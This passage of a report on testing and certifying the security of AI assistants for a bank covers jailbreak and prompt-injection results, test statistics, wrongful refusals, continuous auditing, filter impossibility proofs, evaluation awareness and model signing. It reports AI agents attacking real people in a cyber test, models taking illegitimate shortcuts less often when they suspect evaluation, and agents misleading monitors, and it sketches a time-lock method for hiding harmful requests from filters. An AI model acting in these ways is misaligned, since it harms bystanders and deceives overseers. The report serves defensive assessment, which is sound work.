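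Davies attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards. General capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance between models, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to break. In May 2026 his team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. That time depends on the testers as well as the model. Davies's team has years of practice and its own attack software, and a beginner might take far longer or never succeed.

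FAR.AI expresses the same idea as a dollar cost. Of its 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so finding one costs about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. When an experienced tester designed the attacks, 385 of 500 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost of $24 for cyber, Grok's weakest domain. These amounts assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

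MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, measures how much worse a model behaves under attack. It grades the model's answers to hazardous prompts, then applies publicly known jailbreaks to the same prompts and grades the new answers by the same rules. It calls the difference the Resilience Gap. All 39 models it tested did worse under attack. *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which reports the results, does not name the models, so a bank could not use it to choose a supplier. A model that answers harmful requests freely can show a small gap because it has little room to get worse, so a standard that used the gap would also need a minimum grade.

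All these results depend on how many messages an attacker may send. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared single-message attacks with longer conversations. The change in success rate in longer conversations ranged from a fall of 34.74 percentage points for Nova Lite to a rise of 55.25 for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who reported only single-message results could unknowingly hide a serious weakness.

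For agents, the main concern is prompt injection. In OpenAI's automated test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attempts to plant instructions in material it read, up from 96.23 per cent. The cheaper models that most ChatGPT users get did less well, with GPT-6 Sol resisting 97.13 per cent and GPT-6 Luna 95.80 per cent, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* (roughly, "OpenAI: GPT-6 shows stronger resistance to jailbreak attacks"). UK AISI and the testing company Gray Swan have reported 62,000 vulnerabilities from attacks on agents, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts.

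### Mathematical guarantees

For some simpler models, a proof can replace part of the testing. A classifier is certifiably robust on a given input if no change below a stated size can alter its answer. In a common method called randomised smoothing, the operator makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the answer the model gives most often. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half. The winner then stays the same for every altered image within the distance

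R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The proof works because two similar images produce largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so a small change to the image can shift only a limited share of the votes. The guarantee covers every attacker, adaptive or not. The operator does have to estimate p from a sample, which leaves a small, known chance of error.

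The guaranteed distances are short. For pixel values between 0 and 1, fairly heavy noise (σ = 0.5) and a winning share of 99 per cent, R is about 1.16, because Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. Turning a single pixel of a colour image from black to white changes three values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, which falls outside the guarantee. Tape on a stop sign is a much larger change. Heavy noise also makes the model less accurate on ordinary images.

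This method is poorly suited to language. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but reverses its meaning, and two requests for the same thing may share no words. An attacker writing to a chatbot has no reason to stay close to any particular text. The chatbot's output is also free text, so there is no single correct label to guarantee.

A narrower guarantee is possible against attacks that add words to the end of a harmful request. A filter could check the full prompt, then check it again with the last word removed, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and block the prompt if any version looks harmful. If the filter recognises the harmful request on its own, it will also block that request with any ending of up to 20 words. But the filter has to run 21 times for every prompt, which gives it 21 chances to block a harmless one, and the guarantee doesn't cover reworded requests.

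### What a clean result proves

Without a proof, a tester has to infer a model's resistance from a limited number of attempts. If each attempt has the same independent probability p of success, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 attempts, this chance is 5 per cent when p is 0.99 per cent, so a tester who sees no success in 300 attempts can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below about 1 per cent. For other values of n, the upper limit after no successes is approximately 3/n at the same confidence level.

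An attack success rate of 1 per cent is not very reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 63 per cent for 100 attempts at 1 per cent. GPT-6 Astra resists 99.79 per cent of prompt injection attempts, so an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts, compared with about 18 at the earlier resistance rate of 96.23 per cent. The improvement is large, but someone who can send a bank's assistant thousands of emails might still get through.

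Suppose the bank wants the risk of at least one success over 1,000 attempts to be no more than 5 per cent. The success rate per attempt must then be below 0.0051 per cent, or about 1 in 19,500. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a tester would need about 58,000 attempts without a single success. The tester needs about 58 failed attempts for each attempt the attacker may make, however many that is. A team of people cannot make that many attempts, so the tester would need a program that sends them through an API.

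The bank can also limit the number of attempts. An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the bank blocks the account after ten failed attacks, that chance falls to about 10 per cent. This works only if the bank detects the failed attacks, and attackers can get around it by opening new accounts.

This kind of calculation suits FAR.AI's random test, because its testers drew the attacks at random from a defined pool. They found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 draws, which puts the share of universal jailbreaks in the pool below about 0.3 per cent, before allowing for successes that the judge missed. But the pool contains more than 100 million combinations, so if the draws were representative of all of them, it could still contain some 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

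The assumption of independent attempts fails when an attacker adapts. The attacker learns something about the defence from each failure, so the hundredth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than the first. The assumption also fails when an unimaginative tester rewords one idea 300 times. Those attempts are closer to a single attempt than to 300, so the calculation gives far too much confidence.

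An average success rate of 1 per cent can mean that every attack has a 1 per cent chance of working, or that one attack in 100 works every time. In the second case, whoever finds the working attack can reuse it and share it. The tester should therefore repeat each successful attack and report how often it works again.

UK AISI published a case study in November 2026 on a related problem with programs that monitor AI agents. It found that the choice of attack policy can make an evaluation misleading. The results apply only to the kinds of attack the tester chose, however many attempts the tester makes.

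One partial remedy is to count teams of testers instead of prompts. Attempts within a team depend on one another, but teams that do not communicate are roughly independent. If five expert teams each spend 20 hours on a model and none finds a universal jailbreak, the same formula gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 45 per cent of comparable teams would find one in that time. This is a weak result for 100 hours of expensive work, but unlike a test with 58,000 prepared prompts, it measures resistance to people who adapt their attacks.

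### Refusals of legitimate requests

A model that refuses everything would pass every test described so far. A standard that limits successful attacks therefore has to limit wrongful refusals too, or developers could comply by making their models refuse more requests. Fable's stronger filter, for example, raised more false alarms on harmless coding requests. Nasr and colleagues saw the same trade-off with filters against prompt injection. Many of their successful attacks looked like ordinary business text, and a filter strict enough to catch them would have blocked far more genuine messages.

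Developers sometimes knowingly accept that a safer model will refuse some legitimate requests. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted the point at which its GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well. If the adjustment means more refusals, a test that only measures resistance to attacks would show the safer behaviour but not the effect on security researchers and others with good reasons to ask. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had earlier trained GPT-6 Astra to be stricter only with users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. Most users are unaffected, but anyone flagged by mistake gets worse service, and a test run from an ordinary account would not detect this.

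OpenAI plots the two kinds of error together, with safe handling of harmful requests on one axis and helpfulness on legitimate requests on the other. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6 Astra does better than its predecessors on both. A model that improves on only one may have reduced one kind of error by increasing the other.

A test of wrongful refusals needs two sets of legitimate requests, because a single average across both can mislead. Ordinary requests show how much the safeguards disrupt everyday work. If a bank's assistant handles 100,000 of them a day and wrongly refuses 1 per cent, it turns away 1,000 requests from customers or employees daily, perhaps to stop a handful of attacks. Requests that resemble attacks, such as a question from the bank's security team about new malware, show whether the model can distinguish them from real attacks. Refusals are common enough to measure without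 enormous samples. If a model refuses 1 per cent of 2,000 ordinary requests, its true refusal rate probably lies between about 0.6 and 1.4 per cent.

China's test rules cap refusals too, but on subjects such as politics and history, so a security standard would need its own questions.

### A sample test clause

The clause below is for a developer that offers a language model through an API. Its numbers are illustrative. Under the 20-hour limit, the ChatGPT model that the British testers broke in six hours would have failed. Claude Fable 5 would probably have passed, because testers had searched for a long time before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak. If the clause allowed no successful attacks at all, every model would fail, and developers would have no reason to try to meet it.

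1. An assessor independent of the developer shall test the complete system, including its filters, at whichever available setting is easiest to attack. The assessor shall also test the model without its filters and report that result separately.
2. The assessor shall choose at least 50 harmful requests in each domain that the developer's policy prohibits. If the model can take actions, the assessor shall add at least 50 actions that an attacker might try to cause. The developer shall not see either list before the test.
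3. Testers shall have the same access as a customer, and a full description of the safeguards. If the weights are public, testers shall have them too.
4. In the fixed part of the test, the assessor shall draw at least 300 attacks at random from a varied pool of known attacks and try each once.
5. In the adaptive part, five expert teams shall work separately for 20 hours each, with automated tools and a computing budget that the assessor states in the report.
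6. Two people shall judge every apparent success without knowing which system produced it. An automated judge may sort the replies first if the assessor publishes its error rates and people check a random sample of the replies it marked as harmless.
7. The system passes if it meets all of these conditions at the same settings:
   - in the fixed part, the assessor can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts succeed (no success in 300 attempts, or at most one in 473)
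   - in the adaptive part, no team finds an attack that works on more than three quarters of the requests in any domain, or on more than three quarters of the listed actions
   - the system refuses at most 1 per cent of 2,000 ordinary requests, and at most 5 per cent of 500 legitimate requests on sensitive subjects.
8. The assessor shall report the number of attempts, the hours and money spent, every success, and how often each successful attack worked when repeated. The result applies only to the version tested, and the developer shall arrange a new test after any significant change to the model, its filters or its permissions.

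## Keeping the assessment continuous

A test result describes one version of a system and the attacks testers knew at the time. Three months later, the developer may have retrained the model, the bank may have connected its assistant to a new database, and someone may have published an attack the testers never tried. Even an unchanged system can become easier to break as attackers learn. ETSI's baseline standard only recommends a new test after a major update.

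"Continuous" assessment can mean several things in a rule. The weakest sense is a full test at fixed intervals, such as once a year. A rule can also require a new test after specified events, or automated tests every day. The most literal sense is monitoring the system whenever it is in use. An annual test by experts may find a new kind of attack, but months late. Monitoring can detect an attack on the day it happens if the monitoring system can identify it.

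### Vassilev's theorem

NIST, the US standards institute, has offered a mathematical reason to keep testing indefinitely. In June 2026 it announced that its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails here are any rules, filters or other checks that decide what a model may process. The proof appears in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026.

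Vassilev builds on Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931, that any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the shortest program that outputs a given text. A million repetitions of one letter need only a very short program. For most random texts, no program is much shorter than the text itself. The proof has four steps:

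1. A policy blocks certain prompts. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by putting harmless words in front of it.
2. Choose a number n and consider, for a blocked prompt x, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
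3. Take any checker that accepts only valid proofs. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. This program has to contain the number n, but a million takes only 20 bits to write down. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the whole is far shorter than a million bits.
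4. If the program ever output a prompt, it would itself be a short program for that prompt, and the statement it had just proved would be false. So the checker never accepts such a proof, although the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

This is Chaitin's theorem applied to blocked prompts, and it holds for large n. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without any information about that length. Every prompt in the proof also comes from the set the policy already blocks, so the proof never produces a harmful prompt that gets through.

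A filter that blocks everything shows the gap. It has only one rule and the theorem applies to it, yet no attacker can get past it. A proof that no finite set of rules is robust would have to exclude this useless filter, for example by requiring the system to answer legitimate requests, but Vassilev's theorem has no such condition.

Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This limit makes the number of prompts finite, so a finite table could in principle list the right verdict on each. Nobody would have the resources to build a table that large, but Gödel's theorem does not concern limits on resources. The second proof is also flawed because Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied if the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt, although the theorem requires a true statement that the checker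 cannot prove.

### Results that concern harm directly

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a limit on detecting harmful behaviour in programs rather than prompts. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. Suppose a program searches for the solution to a puzzle and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A gatekeeper that could confirm every safe program could therefore tell, for every puzzle without a solution, that the search would never end. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules this out.

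The gatekeeper can, however, confirm every violation by running the program until the forbidden operation happens. With a time limit, it can also confirm that a program is safe, but for some programs this takes about as long as the limit. Such cases were rare in simulations of 2.2 million random programs, so the difficulty comes mainly from programs designed to cause it. A gatekeeper can also refuse any program it cannot clear. This turns away some safe programs, but it is a sensible policy for an agent with access to customer accounts.

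The best theoretical result on prompt filters comes from *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025). The result applies to filters that let most innocent prompts through, which excludes a filter that blocks everything, and that run much faster than the model they guard. Filters are usually this fast because operators do not want to pay for two large models to answer one question.

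Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computing. Cryptographers believe that such puzzles exist. The attacker locks a harmful request inside one and hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. A language model normally chooses at random among plausible next words, but the attacker uses the puzzle to determine those choices. The guarded model recovers the puzzle from the words, solves it and carries out the request. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

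Ball and colleagues prove that a model with this weakness exists, but concede that it may be contrived. A commercial model might never solve such a puzzle. The result is more relevant to a bank that puts a lightweight filter in front of a model it does not trust, since whoever trained the model could have built the weakness in. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, no efficient filter can detect the harmful prompts, even one slower than the model. Filters on the model's answers have a similar limit, but Ball and colleagues also construct the measure of harm to suit that proof.

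None of these theorems shows how many attacks get past a particular defence, how much effort it takes to find one, or how often to retest. The experimental results are a better argument for retesting, because adaptive attackers broke most of the published defences that had done well on fixed tests. The theorems are more useful for wording a standard, which should not require an assessor to certify that no successful attack exists and should not allow a small filter to be the only protection around an untrusted model.

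NIST's practical advice does not depend on the proof either. NIST recommends constant red teaming, continuous updates against newly found attacks, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

Updates achieve this only if each one stops more than the attack that prompted it. Suppose a model has 300,000 working jailbreaks and a red team finds ten a week. Fixing them one at a time would remove less than 0.2 per cent of the total in a year. If each fix instead removes a whole family of jailbreaks, the remaining ones may soon become hard to find. British testers measured large gains between two models, which suggests that developers can make these broader fixes, at least for some subjects.

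### When to test again

New weights are the clearest reason to repeat a test, because retraining can change any part of a model's behaviour. A bank that uses a model through an API may not know that the developer has changed it. The bank's contract should therefore guarantee either a fixed version or notice of each update.

The bank can also alter the system without changing the model's weights. A new system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, may weaken refusals that the old one supported. A new tool can give an attacker another place to hide instructions and increase the damage from a successful injection. An assistant that could only read emails needs new tests before it is allowed to send them, even if the model is the same.

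A published attack should trigger a test even if the system hasn't changed. Vassilev points out that attackers who find a weakness in one company's system soon exploit it in others that share it, so an attack on a competitor's model should also trigger a test. If nothing else has triggered a test for some time, one should be run anyway to catch unpublished attacks and changes that nobody thought worth reporting.

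Standards often require retesting only after a "significant" change, and the company decides what is significant. A change's significance is hard to judge in advance, since a single sentence in a system prompt may matter more than a small update to the weights. It would be safer to run inexpensive automated tests after every change and call in experts when the results differ from earlier ones or when the change adds a new ability.

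### Regression tests, red teams and bounties

The tests that need few resources are mostly regression tests, which check that old faults have not returned. Testers add every successful attack to a collection, which a program runs against each new version. Because a model's answers vary, one failed attempt is weak evidence that a fix worked. If an attack still succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the program must try it 14 times to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent.

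Like any fixed test, a regression test built from collected attack prompts reveals little about other attacks, and even less if developers end up training the model on those prompts. They can reduce this problem by withholding some of the prompts from the people who build the safeguards and by having another program write variants.

A standing red team supplies new attacks all year. Its members get to know the system well, so they work faster than a team that arrives for a week, but they may keep reusing methods that worked before. Bringing in a different team for the quarterly or annual test partly corrects for this.

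Outsiders find attacks too, and an AI developer can use a vulnerability disclosure policy to tell them where to report an attack and what it will do with the report. The policy should protect good-faith testers from legal action and cover jailbreaks and prompt injection as well as ordinary software flaws. Researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, but an AI developer may not have a complete fix for a jailbreak by then. In the meantime, the developer may have to block the known versions and tell operators which permissions to remove.

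A bounty brings in testers the developer would never have hired. It can also indicate roughly how much a jailbreak costs to find. If a developer offers $20,000 for a universal jailbreak and nobody claims it for six months, finding one probably costs participants more than that. This inference fails if few skilled people know about the offer, if they can sell the jailbreak elsewhere for more, or if participants have lost interest.

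Each repair needs its own test, on legitimate requests as well as attacks. Anthropic's stricter filter for Fable 5 would have looked like a pure improvement in a regression test made up only of attacks, because the test would have missed the extra false alarms.

### ETSI's specification for continuous auditing

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) describes how a company can turn requirements into automatic checks. ETSI (2026) announced that it developed the specification because audits at a single point in time no longer suffice for systems that keep changing. ETSI offers the voluntary specification as a way to meet the AI Act's duties on risk management and on monitoring products after sale, but acknowledges that the Act does not explicitly require continuous assessment.

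The process has six phases:

- **Scoping (A0).** The provider gathers the laws, standards and company policies that apply to its system into one document. Where they conflict, law comes first, then harmonised standards.
- **Operationalisation (A1).** The provider identifies the risks behind each requirement and chooses something to measure, a threshold, a method and a frequency. It must justify the threshold by how people will use the system. All of this goes into a file that the testing software can read.
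- **Gathering evidence (A2).** Software collects logs, outputs and test results and calculates the measurements.
- **Analysis (A3).** The software compares each measurement with its threshold.
- **Reporting (A4).** It produces a report that links each result to the original requirement and to the evidence, and updates the system's conformity status.
- **Follow-up (A5).** The provider corrects any failure, and the next cycle shows whether the correction worked.

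A new cycle can start on schedule, after an update, or in response to an event such as a security anomaly. The software runs an assessment whenever the provider deploys a new model. If a result misses its threshold, the provider or certifier must revoke or adjust the conformity status.

One of ETSI's examples is an assistant that summarises customer support tickets and might leak personal data. A scanner checks its outputs and logs every week and at each deployment, and the system passes if the scanner finds personal data in at most 0.5 per cent of them. In the sample report the figure is 0.3 per cent, so the system conforms. An assistant that writes 100,000 summaries a week could leak personal data in 500 of them and still pass. In the other example, a sales forecasting model scores 0.27 on a measure of changes in its input data, above the limit of 0.20. It becomes "non-conformant (temporary)",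 and the provider has about a week to retrain it.

Neither example involves an attacker, but the bank could write a security requirement in the same form. It might allow at most 1 per cent of attempts from its regression collection to succeed, measured weekly and at every deployment. Expert red teaming doesn't fit a weekly cycle, so the bank could enter the latest expert result in the file with an expiry date, after which the status would lapse.

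The provider may assess itself, give the evidence to an outside assessor, or seek certification. A certifier with direct access to the evidence could issue what ETSI calls a "living certificate", which the certifier's software renews or revokes as new results arrive. The specification also lets one system's assessment query another's. If the developer of the bank's model lost its conforming status, the bank's assessment could automatically record the change.

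The scheme detects change well, but the provider still chooses the metrics and proposes the thresholds. ETSI does require the provider to record sources of measurement error, including errors by any AI used in the tests. This matters for jailbreaks, where automated judges often make mistakes. Automatic reporting gives an auditor more evidence, but that evidence is no more trustworthy, because the company under assessment supplies it.

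### Attacks that EU law requires banks to undergo

The EU already requires most financial firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Supervisors also select certain firms, mainly large ones, for threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. The testers first study who would realistically attack the firm and how, then use those methods against its live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the exercise, so the exercise also tests whether the defenders notice the attack.

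The bank must then plan repairs. The authority confirms that the test followed the rules but does not give a pass mark. The supervisor can ask for more or less frequent tests depending on the firm's risk.

An AI standard could borrow the combination of routine annual tests and a rarer, deeper attack, but three years between the deeper attacks is far too long. A system that changes every two weeks would change 78 times in that period.

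Attacking live systems is also riskier when the attacker is an AI agent. In 2026, agents in one of the British institute's cyber tests acted against real people outside the exercise. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened internet access and monitoring. It was ready to resume most of its evaluations around the start of October. A rule that depends on regular tests should therefore specify what happens to a certificate when the tester has to stop.

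### A schedule for a system that changes every two weeks

Suppose a full assessment takes four weeks and the bank changes its assistant every two. Assessors start on version 1 when it goes live. They finish on the day version 3 replaces version 2, so their certificate describes a system that the bank stopped using two weeks earlier. If the next assessment starts in week 13, the bank has only the version 1 certificate until the new results arrive in week 17, when version 9 goes live.

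A schedule that divides the tests by how quickly testers can run them and how likely the results are to have changed is better than holding back each version until assessors have finished with it. Holding versions back would take 26 full assessments a year, enough to keep two teams busy all year, and every security fix would reach the bank's customers four weeks late. Stopping all changes during an assessment would delay fixes too. The figures in this schedule are illustrative.

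| When | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | All past successful attacks, 14 times each; 300 random known attacks; 2,500 legitimate requests | One day |
| New weights, tools or filters | The same, plus one expert team working on what changed | Three days |
| A relevant published attack | That attack and variants of it | Two days |
| Every quarter | Full assessment by several independent expert teams | Four weeks |
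| All the time | Monitoring, a disclosure channel and a bounty | Continuous |

With 500 past attacks in the collection, testing each change involves 9,800 requests. At ten seconds each and 20 at a time, they take less than an hour and a half. Human review takes up most of the day. An automated judge that wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of failed attacks as successes, as FAR.AI's did, would produce nearly 170 false alarms for people to check.

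An urgent security fix could go live after the automated tests, with the expert work to follow. The other exception is giving the assistant power to move money. The bank should wait for the experts before doing that, because the old certificate doesn't cover that power.

Small changes can add up. If a rule lets the attack success rate rise by half a percentage point with each change, six changes in a quarter could raise it by three points without any of them failing. Each version should therefore be compared with the last fully assessed version as well as the one just before it.

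Repeated testing also increases the chance of a wrong result. A system that attackers can break once in 1,000 attempts is well inside a 1 per cent limit, but it has a 26 per cent chance of being broken at least once in 300 attempts. If the rule allows no successful attacks, the system would fail about seven of its 26 tests a year. Letting the developer repeat a failed test until the system passes would make the rule too lenient. A system exactly at the 1 per cent limit has only a 5 per cent chance of passing a single test, but about a 73 per cent chance of passing at least once in 26 tries. A standard could instead require a larger second sample after a failure, count both samples together, and make the developer report every run.

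The certificate should name the version the experts assessed, list the changes since then with their automated test results, and give an expiry date. A customer could then see that version 6 is live, that experts last examined version 1, and that nobody has yet attacked the payment tool added in version 4.

### Models that recognise tests

Testing a model more often is of limited value if it behaves differently during tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developer intends. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese models going from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within months.

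Recognising a test matters for security only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to find out whether it does by examining the model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But Anthropic did not report whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

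*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same change lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one very obvious trap, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

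*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports a gap in the other direction. All six models tested did worse in safety tests than when they faced comparable decisions in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its score, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered the score. This may explain part of peralice's result, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

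A test can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is. A model that spots a planted email may resist instructions that it would have followed in a real inbox. Or it may conclude that nobody can get hurt and do something it would otherwise refuse. During the British institute's incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on unsound grounds, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think the situation is simulated.

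Good behaviour is weaker evidence. In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, so only the attempts it does not suspect are informative. If it suspected 96 per cent of 300 attempts, 12 would be left. If none of those 12 succeeded, a tester could be 95 per cent confident only that the success rate was below 22 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for 300 informative attempts. The real loss is probably smaller, because the institute's figure concerned alignment tests and a model that considers the possibility of a test may not act on it. The loss also depends on how the model behaves in service, since a model that suspects a test all the time, including at the bank, may behave much the same there as it does in testing.

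Testers should therefore measure how a system's behaviour changes when it can tell it is being tested. They can run the same scenario with and without signs of a test, build scenarios from real records with the personal data removed, and compare test results with what the system does in use. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has started to track this difference. The banks' penetration tests are secret for the same reason, although it is easier to hide a test from staff than from a model that inspects every file it receives. Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always state there that it was aware of being tested.

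The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, would rely less on tests before release. Its paper *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends releasing models in stages, collecting live data, handling incidents and renewing authorisation repeatedly. For the bank, this could mean giving a new assistant to 50 employees first, then adding customers and permissions as evidence accumulates.

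Operators commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. An agent that gives a plausible but false reason for an action may mislead the monitor as well as the tester. The bank should therefore test the monitor too by having a red team carry out harmless imitations of forbidden actions and counting how many the monitor catches. Limits on what the assistant can do, such as a cap on payments, still work when the monitor misses something.

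## Delivering a model unaltered

The bank needs a way to check that the files on its servers are the version that testers examined. The published hashes that ETSI's standard requires are not enough, because an attacker could replace them along with the files. Digital signatures make this substitution much harder. The developer signs the files with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who changes the files cannot produce a new signature in the developer's name without the private key.

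### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single signature can cover all of a model's files, including its configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

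Take a model with 40 billion weights at two bytes each, or 80 gigabytes. Hugging Face recommends files of about 20 gigabytes, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), so the developer would upload four large files and several small ones. Signing and checking them takes six steps:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file. With SHA-256, a common method, each hash is 256 bits long however large the file is, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.
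2. The software writes a manifest, which lists the path and hash of each file.
3. The developer signs the manifest, either with a long-lived key or through Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the developer logs in to an existing account, and the service issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity for a short time.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change old ones. The software saves the manifest, signature, certificate and proof of the log entry in one small file beside the model.
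5. After downloading the model, the bank enters the identity it expects the signer to have. Its software checks the signature, certificate and log entry, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.
6. The bank repeats the check each time it loads the model, because someone could have changed the files on its own disks since the download.

Red Hat tried this on a small model from IBM's Granite family. The check succeeded at first, then failed after the tester deleted one configuration file. Signing the manifest also stops an attacker from combining files from different versions, a mix that would pass if each file had its own signature.

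Step 6 can be slow for the largest models. At an assumed speed of one gigabyte a second, hashing our 80-gigabyte model takes 80 seconds, but a one-terabyte model takes nearly 17 minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that such delays make checking at every stage impractical on ordinary processors, and proposes hashing on the graphics chips that run the model. A bank that restarts its assistant once a week can probably accept the delay, but a service that starts new copies every few minutes may need faster hashing.

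None of the six steps shows that the bank's files are the ones the assessor tested. To check this, the assessor has to put the hash of the manifest in the test report, and the bank has to compare it with the hash of its own manifest. Google (2025), which helped develop the signing software, wants to extend the system to signed evaluation results, which would let software make this comparison automatically.

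A bank that uses a model through an API has no files to hash. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs individual answers to show which model version produced them, so the bank has to rely on its contract.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with access to a particular key or account signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but it does not show that the model is safe. If a developer unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages, its signature on the backdoored model would still be valid. Google accepts this limit, since its guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. A dishonest developer can also sign a model it has sabotaged, although the signature makes it hard for the developer to deny later that it released the file.

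A signature protects only the files listed in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack on deployments that signed some files, such as the weights, but left templates and other supporting files unsigned, so an attacker could change those files without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack, but this is rare on open hubs, where people treat templates and configuration as freely editable. The Hugging Face attacker promoted hidden malware by rewriting one such file, a chat template. A standard should therefore require the signature to cover every file that the loading software reads.

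### Adoption

Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models on public hubs for 2025 or 2026, but indirect evidence suggests there are few. IBM signs Granite models, for example, but still calls the feature experimental on its *Signature verification* page. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes Hugging Face's approach as trusting all uploads, with automatic scanning and badges for verified organisations. A badge helps the bank find the right account, but it doesn't show whether someone has altered the files in it.

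Hubs could sign models themselves. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), in a prototype at Kaggle, Google's model hub, authors uploaded models as usual and the hub signed each one with the uploader's identity. The hub also checked the signature and displayed the result. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which included Hugging Face, gives some reason to expect this to work. It found that requiring signatures increased their number, dedicated tools improved their quality, and people who started signing tended to continue.

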